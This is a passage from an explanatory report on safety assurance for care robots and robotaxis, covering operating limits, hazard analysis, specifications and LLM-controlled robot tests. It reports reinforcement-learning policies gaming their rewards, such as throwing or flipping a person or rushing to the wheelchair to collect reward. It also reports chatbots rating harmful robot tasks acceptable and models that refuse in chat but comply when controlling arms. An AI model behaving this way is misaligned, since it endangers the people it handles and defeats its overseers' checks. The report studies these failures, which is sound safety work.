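| Passages | At least 0.7 m clear | The robot's depth camera |
| Rooms | Living room, kitchen and bedroom | The robot's map |
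| Light | Enough to recognise a face at 2 m | The robot's camera |
| Animals | None loose | The robot's camera, with some errors |
| Visitors | Must know how to stop the robot | Nobody, unless the user explains it to them |
| User's body | Can sit up and grip a cup unaided | A nurse, every three months |
| User's memory | Can understand a question and refuse | A nurse, every three months |

A robotaxi operator can enforce many operating limits from a control room, but in a flat with an eldercare robot, the resident controls most of them. The resident may put the rug back because the floor is cold, or look after a daughter's dog for the weekend, and will not think of either as a change to a safety document.

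The last two rows are the most troublesome. Software that recognises unfamiliar inputs may detect a new rug when it appears, but sight, strength and memory fade gradually, and the robot can only estimate them from how the person answers and moves. If a nurse checks them every three months, the robot may work outside its limits for nearly that long before anyone knows. More frequent checks would shorten the gap but use some of the human time the robot was meant to save.

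In 2024, representatives of six British regulatory and assurance bodies met in Manchester to discuss inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler et al., 2025) reports that one challenge raised was ensuring that the operational domain and its boundaries are complete and correct. Those robots inspect railways, nuclear sites and pier poles, where the owner controls access to some extent. A home can change enough within a day to make a correct description of it outdated.

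### The Hobbit trials

The developers of Hobbit, a wheeled robot with one arm and a touchscreen, dealt with this problem mainly by choosing the trial homes carefully. *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023) describes the trials, which ran from April to August 2015. The team rotated five robots through the homes of 18 people in Austria, Greece and Sweden, leaving one in each home for about three weeks, for a total of 371 days. The participants were aged 75 to 90, lived alone, and had either fallen in the previous two years or worried about falling. They could use the robot as they liked, with no researcher present.

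Hobbit could pick things up from the floor, deliver reminders, lead exercises and call for help. After three hours without contact with the user, it was meant to patrol the home to find them and ask for a reply. If none came, it would call out at intervals for 15 minutes and then start an emergency call. The developers chose three hours so that the robot would find a fallen person before dehydration harmed them.

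The entry criteria amounted to an ODD. They excluded homes with stairs, high doorsteps, carpets that nobody could remove, or no way to connect to the internet. They also excluded people who had pets that roamed freely, people with a pacemaker, and people too cognitively impaired to understand the robot. In the homes that qualified, the team sometimes removed carpets, mirrors, cables and furniture, and put ramps over thresholds. Even so, Vincze and Bajones report in *What a Year of Trials with a Mobile Robot in User Homes* that some doorways were only 0.7 m wide, which left 7 cm on each side of the 0.56 m wide robot.

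Such exclusions quickly reduce the number of people a robot can serve. If each of five exclusions ruled out a fifth of homes, independently of the others, only 33% of homes (0.8⁵) would remain. The people left out are often those with the greatest need. Hobbit's criteria would have excluded Brian Marquis, who has dementia, because he lives with his wife. Robotaxi companies face the same trade-off, as Waymo found when California barred its cars from freeways. However, passengers a robotaxi cannot serve can usually take another car.

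Despite the narrow domain, many of the robot's functions did not work reliably. Bajones reports how many of the 268 days of use each function failed or only partly worked. Subtracting those days shows that picking up objects worked fully on 14 days and reminders on 18. The emergency function worked fully on only 155 days (58%), and sending the robot to a chosen place on 183.

The robots raised 555 emergency alarms and users raised 94, but no real emergency happened in any of the homes. Many of the robots' alarms came from the fall detector. Others came during the exercise programme, when the software mistook arm movements for a signal for help. The trials therefore produced plenty of evidence about false alarms but none about missed falls. This is unsurprising because about a third of people over 65 fall in a given year, and the trials add up to roughly one person-year. The robot also stayed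 out of some rooms for privacy or space reasons, so a person who fell there would have had to hear it calling and answer.

Vincze and Bajones report that one participant ended the trial early after the robot twice left its docking station for no apparent reason. After the second time, the participant no longer felt safe. A hazard analysis might well rate the robot's behavior as harmless, since nobody was hurt.

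Hobbit was a low-cost prototype from 2015, so its failure rates are weak evidence of how often a robot sold in 2026 would fail. But the conditions the team had to exclude, such as pets, carpets and doorsteps, are just as common in homes now.

### Finding hazards with guide words

Engineers often use hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed in the 1970s, to list what can go wrong inside the limits. Analysts combine each parameter of a process with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For example, "more" applied to temperature gives "temperature too high", and the analysts then look for causes, consequences and safeguards. The guide words are meant to prompt ideas that might not come up in an open discussion.

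*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts the method to robots. A robot has no single temperature or flow to vary, so the analyst first describes each task in UML, a standard diagram language, with the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. One example is MIRAS, a robotic walker for care centres that helps people stand up, walk and sit down. The standing-up task has nine conditions, including that the walker is in front of the patient, that its battery will last until the patient has sat down again, and that the patient holds both handles throughout. Applying six guide words to each condition gives 54 deviations to consider.

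Applying the guide word "no" to the condition "the robot is in front of the patient" describes a situation in which the patient tries to stand while the walker is in the wrong place, which could demand too much effort and end in a fall. The guide word "other than" covers a condition that the software takes to be true when it is false, or the reverse, which for a function that depends on machine learning is an ordinary misclassification. For example, if the software wrongly registers that the patient is holding both handles, the walker may start to lift someone who is holding only one.

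For MIRAS, the analyst considered 317 deviations from the task descriptions and 676 from the messages between patient and walker. The analysis identified 16 hazards and led to recommendations such as a regular signal to the staff's control panel, with an alarm if the signal stops. It took less than half a month of one person's work. It found every hazard an earlier expert workshop had found and some new ones, including that the walker might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

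This is a good result for so little work, but it comes from a comparison with another analysis done on paper, not with accidents. Guiochet states that no single technique finds every hazard, and that this one leaves out surroundings such as the level of light. That omission matters a great deal for a learned function, because the analysis can show that misreading the handles would be dangerous, but not that low sun through the window or a patient's gloves would cause the misreading.

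### Asking who is supposed to act

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concentrates on control. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as the death of a road user, and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of everyone and everything that gives commands, with the information each receives. For each command, the analyst asks whether it could do harm if it is missing, comes when it should not, comes too early or too late, stops too soon, or lasts too long. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why that might happen.

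In the Uber car, either the software or the operator could give the command to brake hard. Asking what would happen if neither did reveals the problem with the one-second delay, during which the software waited for the operator to act without signaling that it was waiting. An analyst could have found this in the design documents without thinking of a woman with a bicycle. The method is attractive because it works from the structure of control, so it doesn't need a complete list of the things that might appear in the road.

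This looks easier in hindsight than it would have been at the time. A real analysis of a robotaxi may have thousands of entries, and a reviewer at Uber could have closed this one on the grounds that trained operators watch the road. The analyst must also find out separately how often the software's picture of the world is wrong, and in which circumstances, because STPA does not provide that information.

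Both methods suit the home well, because a robot has few tasks there and staff or relatives can help describe them. For example, an analyst who applied STPA to Hobbit's patrol would have to ask what happens if the person has fallen in a room the robot cannot enter and is unable to answer the robot. The robot would start an emergency call, but only after the three-hour wait and another 15 minutes of calling out. The analyst would then have to ask whether anyone would respond to that call after so many false ones.

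### Known and unknown scenarios

The Uber car reported no sensor or system failure on its last trip. Its equipment worked as designed, and traditional safety engineering helps little in such a case because it concentrates on faults. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a fault, because a function cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, copes badly with variations in sensor input, or makes an unexpected decision. ISO notes that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning.

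The standard's central idea is the triggering condition, a circumstance that makes a system behave dangerously even though nothing in it is broken. These conditions include reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the Uber car, the triggering condition was roughly a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. For Hobbit, arm exercises triggered false calls for help.

The standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them:

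- Known and not hazardous: the maker keeps testing these, to confirm that they stay safe.
- Known and hazardous: the maker changes the design or narrows the ODD until the remaining risk is acceptable.
- Unknown and hazardous: the maker searches for these through long road tests, random simulation and analysis.
- Unknown and not hazardous: these do no harm, though some of them turn up during the search.

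A maker progresses by shrinking both the known and unknown hazardous areas. It can measure progress on the known area by counting open problems, but it has to estimate progress on the unknown area indirectly because the problems there have not been found yet.

The division also depends on how finely the maker describes its scenarios. "Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk" could be classed as known and safe after a good test, while the same crossing with a bicycle remains unknown and hazardous. Splitting scenarios more finely reduces the danger of missing such cases but makes the list longer.

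ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles only. A maker of care robots can borrow the method, but no rule requires it to.

### Scenario catalogues and combinations

Car makers can build on existing scenarios. In 2007 the US Department of Transportation published a typology of 37 pre-crash scenarios based on police-reported crashes. The German research project PEGASUS later popularised a way of describing a scenario at three levels of detail. The first level is a sentence, such as "a slower car cuts in ahead". The second gives ranges for the speeds and the gap between the cars. The third sets exact values, such as speeds of 60 km/h and 40 km/h and a gap of 10 metres, so one sentence can generate thousands of tests.

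A catalogue drawn from crash records is biased towards situations in which people fail, such as running into the car in front while looking at a phone. Developers have to add the machine's own weaknesses, using analysis, simulation and their test fleets. For example, a system can lose the record of where a pedestrian has been when it reclassifies her as a different kind of object. No comparable catalogue seems to exist for care robots, and home accident statistics record falls and burns in far less detail than police record collisions.

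A catalogue of conditions grows very quickly when it has to cover their combinations. Suppose a robotaxi team describes each test by twelve factors, such as light, rain, road layout, and the type and movement of the road user ahead. If each factor has five values, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations. A thousand computers, each running one simulated test per second, would finish in just under three days, which a large company could afford. Four more factors would extend the work to nearly five years. For an eldercare robot tested physically by handing cups to people, even a few thousand tests would be a large programme.

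The usual shortcut is pairwise testing, in which the team tests every value of each factor at least once with every value of every other factor, rather than testing every possible combination. Twelve factors with five values each form 66 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,650 to cover. A single test covers 66 of them, one for each pair of factors, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all.

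Pairwise testing works well for ordinary software. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined recorded software failures and found that one or two factors were enough to trigger most of them, and none needed more than six. But pairwise testing misses many dangers that need three factors at once. Twelve factors with five values each form 220 triples, and each triple has 125 combinations of values, for a total of 27,500. Fifty tests can cover at most 50 × 220 = 11,000 of these, so at least 60% go untested. A detector that fails only when a pedestrian carries an umbrella in the rain at night may easily pass a pairwise suite.

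A more basic weakness is that the method combines only the values someone has listed. The Uber failure may have required just two, "pushing a bicycle" and "away from a crosswalk". A pairwise suite would have included that test if both values had been on the list, but not otherwise.

One passed test is also weaker evidence of reliability for a learned function than for conventional code. "Night, pedestrian, bicycle" covers many different coats, bicycles and street lamps, and the detector may recognise one example and miss the next. The team therefore has to test each combination many times with varied details, which reduces the saving.

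### Estimating what nobody has seen

A method that Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked out in the 1940s gives one indirect estimate of the unknown. Suppose that a robotaxi company has logged 10,000 incidents and sorted them into kinds, and that 120 of the incidents are of a kind seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a kind never seen before is the number of these singletons divided by the total:

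120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

This works because the next incident relates to the full log in almost the same way that a randomly chosen logged incident relates to the other 9,999. A randomly chosen incident has a 1.2% chance of being one of the 120 singletons, in which case none of the others is of its kind. Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by a tenth or two of a percentage point. If the fleet logs 1,000 incidents a week, the company should expect about twelve of next week's incidents to be of unfamiliar kinds.

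The calculation assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones, so it becomes invalid if the service moves to a snowy city. The result also depends on how staff sort the incidents, since finer categories produce more singletons. Finally, the calculation doesn't weight unfamiliar kinds of incident by severity, even though a single new way of failing to detect a child would be a reason to stop the service, while twelve new shapes of traffic cone would only be a nuisance.

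The log must also be complete. *Log Data Analysis of Long-Term Household Trials* (Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, 2016) reports that a software bug caused the Hobbit team to lose the data for 119 of the 371 days. The team recovered some data for 36 of those days but could not tell how much was still missing. A log can omit events even when no data is lost. If a fall detector creates a record only when it detects a fall, the falls it misses leave no record, and no formula applied to the log will reveal them.

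### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that rare events may prevent developers from making self-driving cars safe enough by test-driving them and fixing the problems they find. This approach works if a few kinds of surprise account for most of the danger, but not if the danger is spread over a huge number of kinds, each extremely rare. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

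Two imaginary cities show the difference. In both, a robotaxi meets a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles on average. The first city has ten kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in a million miles. The second has 10,000 kinds, and each occurs once in a billion miles. The company drives ten million miles in each city and permanently fixes every kind of surprise it meets.

In the first city, the fleet would meet each kind of surprise about ten times on average over that distance, so the company would almost certainly find and fix them all. In the second, the fleet would meet about 100 surprises, nearly all of different kinds, and fixing them would remove 1% of the problem. Its cars would then meet a surprise every 101,000 miles instead of every 100,000. Even 271.3 million miles, Waymo's rider-only total at the end of June 2026, would reveal only about 24% of the kinds in the second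 city.

The Good–Turing estimate can help distinguish the two cities. If the company logged 100 surprises without fixing any, hardly any would be singletons in the first city, but about 99 would be in the second. To answer Koopman, a company could publish its share of singletons over time, using categories fixed in advance, and show that the share falls and stays low when the service enters a new city.

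A machine also does not need to know each kind of surprise if one response suits many of them. A car that slows down for any object moving towards its path can treat a pedestrian, a runaway pram and an escaped animal in much the same way. The Uber software did nearly the opposite by assuming that any object it could not classify would stay still. Learned models may also generalise to things that were not in their training data, which is partly why Waymo's cars use a vision-language model. The most useful evidence of how far they generalise would come from tests on surprises that the developers had deliberately withheld from training.

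A company can also measure total harm directly. If its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, that is evidence that the combined danger from all the rare kinds of surprise is tolerable, even if most of them remain unknown. This is probably the strongest reply for a large robotaxi fleet. It leaves open whether the company can reduce the remaining danger by fixing one surprise at a time, which is the part of the argument that troubles engineers most.

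The Uber crash and Hobbit's failures involved common conditions, not rare ones from a heavy tail. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and a robot meant to pick things up from the floor will encounter objects there. Where makers still miss such conditions, better hazard analysis will prevent more harm than speculation about rare ones.

Rare events may nevertheless make up a larger share of what happens in homes than on streets, because households differ so much. An event that happens in a home once in 1,000 days on average had only about a 31% chance of occurring during Hobbit's 371 days. A maker with 1,000 robots in use would collect 371 robot-days of data in about nine hours, if the logging worked and the families agreed to share the data.

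## Saying what correct behaviour is when no number captures it

Someone must define good behaviour before anyone can use a log of what robots did in people's homes to judge whether they behaved well. Every kind of guarantee depends on such a definition. A proof shows that a system meets a specification, which is a statement of correct behaviour exact enough to test or prove a system against, and a failure rate measures how often the system departs from it. If the specification is wrong, even a flawless proof or a tiny failure rate guarantees the wrong behaviour.

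### Turning "detect every pedestrian" into a requirement

The requirement "detect every pedestrian" is incomplete, because a detector that reported a pedestrian in every camera frame would satisfy it, and the car would never move. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) lists some of the details the requirement must state: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, the distance and degree of occlusion at which the detector must still find one, and how many misclassifications in a row the car can tolerate.

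Some of these questions have numerical answers. A car at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) that takes 0.2 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at 7 m/s², needs 15.5 metres to stop. If a pedestrian comes into view 40 metres ahead, the car can travel another 24.5 metres before it has to react, so a detector that processes ten frames a second can miss her in 18 frames in a row. If she comes into view at 20 metres, it can miss only three. A detector that is right in 95% of frames may or may not stay within these limits, depending on how many frames it misses in a row.

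The term "pedestrian" is harder to define. A child on a scooter, a man asleep in the gutter and a passenger climbing out of a taxi are all people in the road. Uber's software never classed the woman with the bicycle in Tempe as a pedestrian, though she was also a person in the road.

Burton writes a safety requirement as a contract:

for every input *i*, A(*i*) ⇒ G(*i*, M(*i*))

Here M(*i*) is the system's output, A is a set of assumptions about the surroundings, and G is the guarantee the output must satisfy when the assumptions hold. The guarantee does not apply otherwise, so a manufacturer can make the contract easier to meet by adding assumptions. If A includes "at least half of the body is visible", the detector may miss a child whose head is barely visible above a parked car's bonnet without breaking the contract. Burton considers a complete list of correct outputs infeasible for all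 but the most trivial uses of machine learning, so the contract only constrains the output.

"Lift her gently" is even harder to reduce to a number. A cap on total force can't capture it, because lifting a 50 kg woman takes at least 490 newtons however gently the robot does it. A cap on pressure comes closer. The same force produces a pressure of about 5 kilopascals when spread over 0.1 m² of forearm and chest, but about 25 kilopascals through two palms with a combined area of 0.02 m². Yet a robot could keep the pressure low while bending a stiff shoulder the wrong way, letting her nightdress ride up, or starting before she knew it was there.

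### What examples and proxy measures leave out

The usual substitute for a written definition is a set of labelled examples, which can contain decisions that people may not have noticed making. Kuwajima and colleagues' invented requirement, for example, lets a detector mistake more pedestrians for vehicles by night than by day. They explain that pedestrians are numerous on fine days and therefore get priority. This choice is defensible, but it means accepting a higher risk for each person who walks home after dark, which a table of percentages does not make obvious.

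A label can also be right for one purpose and wrong for another. An annotator could reasonably label someone pushing a bicycle as either a pedestrian or a cyclist. The choice matters little when counting road users, but it matters a great deal when software uses the label to predict how the person will move.

Examples of good behaviour alone may not show a machine what to avoid. *HazardArena* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and spoken instructions directly into robot movements. It uses pairs of scenes with the same layout and required movement, where the action is safe in one and unsafe in the other. An invented example is putting a plastic jug down on a worktop or on a hot hob. Further training on safe examples alone could make the models better at the unsafe actions too, because it improved their skill without teaching them which actions were unsafe.

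A proxy measure replaces what a maker cares about with something easier to count. A robotaxi company might count hard braking as a sign of poor driving, but then a car that brakes hard for a child scores worse than one that passes too close without braking. The maker of Robbie, the New Hampshire couple's robot, might count reminders delivered, but Robbie could deliver all twelve of the day's reminders to drink while Brian Marquis drank nothing. Such measures are useful for spotting changes, but they become misleading once a team or a training program optimizes for them.

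### The AIREC lifting experiment

In reinforcement learning, the program that chooses the robot's movements, called a policy, tries out actions in simulation. A reward function scores the results, and training adjusts the policy to raise its total score. In *Into My Arms*, published in November, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) used this method to teach a humanoid robot to move a person from a bed to a wheelchair. The robot, AIREC, has a wheeled base, two arms and 35 separately controlled movements. The simulated person had 15 joints, was 155 cm tall and weighed between 11 and 33 kg.

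For comparison, the team first trained policies with a plain reward for bringing the robot's hands close to the person and the person close to the wheelchair. They ran the training five times from different random starting points. In the harder version of the task, where the wheelchair was further away and behind an obstacle, one policy carried the person upside down by the ankles. Two launched the person overhead and behind the robot. A fourth came closer to success but flipped the person through a full circle. Only the fifth succeeded. In the easier version, the policies typically threw the person, dropped them from one hand into the other, or lifted them by a single thigh or the head.

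Nothing had malfunctioned. A body flying towards a wheelchair is getting closer to it, and the reward function measured closeness.

Miller and colleagues then added three kinds of structure:

- They marked eight points on the robot and five on the person, and paired them up, for example a hand with the person's left shoulder. The policy could observe the distances between paired points and earned reward for closing them, so it learned to use its arms and chest as well as its hands.
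- They multiplied the reward for transport by a "gate", σ = 1/(1 + e^((*d* − 0.3)/*k*)), where *d* is the largest distance in metres between selected pairs and *k* sets how sharply the gate closes. With an illustrative *k* of 0.05, a policy keeps 98% of the transport reward at a distance of 10 cm and about 0.2% at 60 cm. Throwing the person therefore stops paying.
- They drew a rough path through the air for the person's body to follow, which led round the obstacle.

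With all three in place, the policies carried the person in the same style in every run of both versions, apart from details such as whether a hand held the thigh or the calf. The plain version also lacked the extra body points, so the comparison does not show how much of this consistency came from the reward alone. A simpler test with a large ball separates the effects. With the extra points, the robot hugged the ball with both arms, lifted it and then threw it. The gate made it hold on, and the path got the ball over the edge of the target box.

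The additions discourage throwing without forbidding it. They supply only about 5 to 10% of the total reward, and the policies drifted away from the suggested path later in training. The team also had to close other loopholes. At first they rewarded accurate placement in the wheelchair at every time step, and the policy rushed to the chair to collect reward for longer. An attempt in the easier version lasts 300 steps. Suppose a careful policy arrives at step 200 and scores 0.9 a step from then on, while a hasty one arrives at step 150 and scores 0.7. The careful policy collects 90 and the hasty one collects 105. To fix this, the team rewarded only the change in the score from one step to the next. These changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, so arriving earlier earns no extra reward.

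Policies also exploited the simulated wheelchair, which could not move. They pushed hard against it while lowering the person, which would have tipped a real chair over. The team found each of these problems by watching what a policy did, then changed the reward or the simulation to exclude it. This is sensible, but it only removes bad behaviour that somebody has seen.

On the physical robot, the team replayed movements recorded in simulation, at a third of the speed and without feedback, so the robot could not adapt if the load slipped. It lifted a mannequin 155 cm tall from a hospital bed, put it in a wheelchair and let go, with no human help during the transfer. Miller and colleagues believe that no humanoid had done this before. However, the mannequin weighed only 15 kg, compared with about 45 kg for even a slim adult of that height, and the team had loosely wrapped its wrists and knees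 together. The same recording worked on some attempts and failed on others, and the robot's safety limits often stopped it while it was lowering the mannequin. The paper does not report a success rate.

The motors are also too weak for most adults. Miller and colleagues calculate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre out would take about 375 newton metres from each shoulder motor, but the motors are rated for 220. They seem to have assumed that one shoulder carries the whole person and a 25 kg arm (75 × 10 × 0.5 = 375). If the two shoulders shared the person equally, each would need about 250, which is still too much. Stronger motors exist, so the team regards safety as the more fundamental barrier. They write that a typical neural-network policy comes with no certificate that a small change in its situation will not lead to an unsafe action.

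Even with a certificate, someone would have to define "unsafe" for a person who feels pain. When the team trained policies with random shoves of 300 to 500 newtons to imitate spasms, the robot learned to grip more tightly. A tighter grip makes a fall less likely, but it could hurt someone with fragile skin or a broken rib. The team chose the paired body points with comfort in mind, but neither the simulated person nor the mannequin could report discomfort. Miller and colleagues want touch sensing over the robot's whole body before it handles people.

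### Opening the curtains

Written rules avoid one weakness of a reward function, because people can read them and object to them. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for writing rules that reflect social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers first agree on broad principles, such as privacy. They link each principle to something the robot can do or detect, and write simple rules. Then they look for cases in which a rule would violate another principle, decide which should prevail, add an exception to the rule and check the result again.

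Their example is a robot that helps someone dress. Respect for the user's choices suggests that when she tells the robot to open the curtains, it should open them. But she may be undressed, and the neighbours could see in, so the group adds an exception. If she is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. This protects her privacy but overrules her, which may upset her badly. The group therefore adds an exception to the exception, under which the robot opens the curtains if she is highly distressed.

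Townsend and colleagues mention that an exception would also be needed when it is night and the lights are off, because nobody could see in. Using emotion recognition to detect distress may create a legal duty to tell the user about it, so the group also needs a rule on disclosure. The distress exception can also backfire. If a woman with dementia is distressed because she feels exposed, the robot would respond by opening the curtains.

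To apply the rule and its exceptions, the robot must also understand the request and judge whether the user is undressed and whether she is highly distressed, probably using learned models for all three. If each judgement is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the robot gets all three right only 86% of the time. The rule is clear, but "undressed" and "highly distressed" are no better defined than "pedestrian". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) proposes expressing such rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A woman in a vest could then count as somewhat undressed, but somebody would still have to choose how undressed she must be for the curtains to stay closed.

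Townsend and colleagues do not think anyone could complete the list of exceptions, even in principle. A rule that included every exception would be too long for anyone to learn or use. They suggest stopping when further refinement would add no confidence, though deciding when that point has been reached is itself a matter of judgement.

### Refusing help after a fall

Software can find some conflicts between rules that people overlook. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply the method to a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Two of its draft rules deal with emergencies:

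- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Each rule looks reasonable alone, but they can conflict. Suppose a man falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. The robot must call by 12:03 but must not call before 12:04. A program that checks pairs of rules finds this conflict automatically. The suggested repair is to shorten the ban on calling to one minute, so that after any alarm the robot has at least a minute to call before its deadline.

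A different program, which examines all the rules together, finds a worse flaw. An unconscious man cannot agree to anything, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help for him. Calinescu and colleagues change the exception so that the ban applies only if the person responds and does not agree. To tell whether someone is responsive, they suggest that the robot ask "Are you okay?" and use a learned model to check for a reply. This adds another learned function that can fail, for instance by mistaking a voice on the television for the man's.

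The shorter ban was meant for fires, but it also applies when there is no fire. After the first minute, the revised rule neither forbids a call nor requires one. If a man clearly said no, the robot might call an ambulance soon afterwards or never check on him again, and it would have obeyed the rule in both cases. It would be neater to keep the longer ban and let the smoke alarm override it. Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm priority when they describe the running software, but the same description stops the robot from calling unless the person agrees, and omits the condition about responsiveness. A programmer who worked from that sentence alone would bring back the flaw the analysis had just removed.

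Carers would soon think of further exceptions. A blow to the head can make someone refuse help. A man may refuse and then go silent ten minutes later. The fall detector may have mistaken his stretching exercises for a fall, as Hobbit's did, and a robot that keeps asking whether he is all right becomes a nuisance.

The method is still useful because the people concerned can argue about how the robot should handle a refusal or a fire before anyone has fallen. If they cannot agree, or the robot would need an ability it cannot have, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the project and count that as a good outcome. But a set of such rules does not define good care. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that SLEEC rules govern how a system responds to particular circumstances and do not set its overall goals.

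### Leaving the judgement to a language model

Developers could avoid writing exceptions by having a large language model control the robot, since such models learn from vast amounts of text about how people treat one another. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested whether the models' judgement was good enough. They used four chatbots available in December 2023: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot (based on GPT-4), ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and HuggingChat with Meta's Llama 2.

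Each chatbot received a prompt describing a robot controlled by a language model. The robot had arms, could talk to people and received accurate descriptions of its surroundings. The chatbot had to fill in a table, marking each listed task as acceptable or unacceptable, rating its difficulty and briefly explaining the answer. The list mixed ordinary chores with 31 harmful tasks, such as theft and blackmail. HuggingChat rated ten harmful tasks acceptable, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one.

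The only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted was taking away a user's mobility aid without permission, so this must have been Copilot's single failure. Someone who depends on a walking frame is stranded without it, and Hundt and colleagues point out that many wheelchair users think of the chair almost as part of the body. The wording of a task also mattered. All four chatbots rejected sexual predation when the list named it, but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

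The evidence is limited because the chatbots rated text rather than carrying out physical tasks, the researchers ran each version of the prompt only once, and the models are now three years old. The mobility-aid task is also less clear-cut than blackmail. Care staff move walking frames out of the way every day, usually after speaking to the owner. The right response is probably to ask the owner, but the table's only options were "acceptable" and "unacceptable". *EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticises newer tests for the same reason, arguing that a choice between accepting and refusing is too limited a measure of how a robot responds to risk.

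A robot experiment from October 2026 raises a more serious doubt about text-only tests. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* compares how language models respond to the same harmful instructions in writing and when they control a two-armed robot. Two models refused 76% and 100% of the written requests, but neither refused any in 201 trials on the real robot. A model's stated opinion of an action is therefore poor evidence of whether it will carry the action out, and a good score on the 2023 questionnaire would not have shown that a model was safe to put in charge of a robot.

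Most of these tests also place the danger in the instruction. *SayDo* (2026) describes tests with hazardous or adversarial instructions as the largest group, and only some tests place the hazard in the scene. In a care home, the hazard is usually in the scene or the person. For example, "Bring me my tea" is a harmless request unless the tea is scalding and the resident's hands shake.

Test designers still have to decide what counts as harmful, and some now leave part of that decision to a language model as well. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) uses 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, which a language model wrote from a description of each category. It pairs them with 270 benign ones, without which a robot that refused everything would get full marks. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that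 Hundt and colleagues want independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. A certifier would need to decide what a robot should do with the walking frame before testing whether the robot does it.

### Courteous and careful driving

Robotaxis face the same difficulty with manners. Suppose a robotaxi is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, and cars arrive at random, one every 4 seconds on average. If it accepts any gap of at least 5 seconds, it will wait about 5 seconds on average, rising to about 18 if it insists on 8 seconds and 64 if it insists on 12. Taking a short gap may force an oncoming driver to brake, while waiting for a long one holds up the drivers behind, some of whom may try a risky way round. The calculation gives the average wait for each choice, but it can't show which choice is considerate, and drivers in Naples and Oslo would probably disagree about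 that.

A kind act can also be dangerous. On a road with two lanes in each direction, a driver may stop to let a pedestrian cross where there is no crossing. The stopped car hides the pedestrian from drivers in the next lane, and she may walk out in front of one of them. A developer could write "give way to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, unless there is a second lane", and then add "unless the second lane is empty". The exceptions would multiply much as they did for the curtains.

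Training a car on recordings of human drivers avoids having to write down what correct behaviour is, and it teaches the car local habits, such as how closely people merge. But the recordings also contain rolling stops, tailgating and drivers who squeeze past cyclists. The benchmark in UN Regulation 185 is a competent and careful driver, not a typical one, so someone has to choose which recordings to learn from, using an idea of careful driving that doesn't come from the recordings.

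Careful driving also includes slowing down near a school before any child appears, as Philip Koopman argued after the Santa Monica collision. A measure based on near misses would not capture this, because driving past too fast produces no near miss on a day when no child runs out.

### People work without complete specifications too

An obvious reply is that nobody has written a complete specification for human carers or drivers either. Townsend and colleagues note that a carer who helps someone dress naturally asks permission, closes the curtains and checks that the room is warm enough. No manual could cover everything she does. Driving examiners watch a candidate drive for well under an hour before granting a licence that lasts for decades.

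This reply defeats the argument that a machine must stay off the road, or out of the home, until someone has specified its behaviour completely, because people can perform well without such a specification. But it does not supply the missing guarantee, because nobody guarantees human performance in all foreseeable conditions. Societies train, license and insure people, sometimes prosecute them, and tolerate a good deal of harm.

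An examiner can also assume that a person who lifts a patient safely in a test will not carry the next one upside down, because she knows what it is like to have a body. A policy's high score for bringing a patient close to a wheelchair does not justify the same assumption. Language models weaken this objection because they can usually explain why nobody should be carried upside down, but the October robot trials suggest that this knowledge does not reliably govern how they control a robot's arms.

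A mistake in a robot's rules also affects every robot that uses them. If one carer in a thousand would fail to call for help because an unconscious man had not agreed to it, the other 999 would still call. If a maker installed the unrevised fall rule in 10,000 robots, all of them would make this mistake. But the maker could correct all 10,000 overnight, which no care agency can do with its staff.

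A maker can specify part of the job and promise only that part. It can set requirements that engineers can test, such as a maximum pressure on the skin, a deadline for calling for help when a fallen person does not answer, and a list of requests that the robot must pass to a human. The maker could then honestly claim that the robot meets these requirements when its sensors are right, but not that it lifts gently or looks after someone well.

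## What mathematical proof can guarantee

If part of a machine's job has an exact requirement, mathematics can sometimes prove that the machine will meet it in every case of a defined kind, including cases nobody has tested. Such results have the same "if A, then G" form as Burton's contract for a pedestrian detector. The proof shows only that G follows from A. Someone must separately establish that A is true on the street or in the bedroom, which is usually harder.

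### Proving that a network's answer is stable

Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a neural network change its answer, even when a person would not notice the difference. Neural-network verification tries to rule this out for a given image *x*. The aim is to prove that

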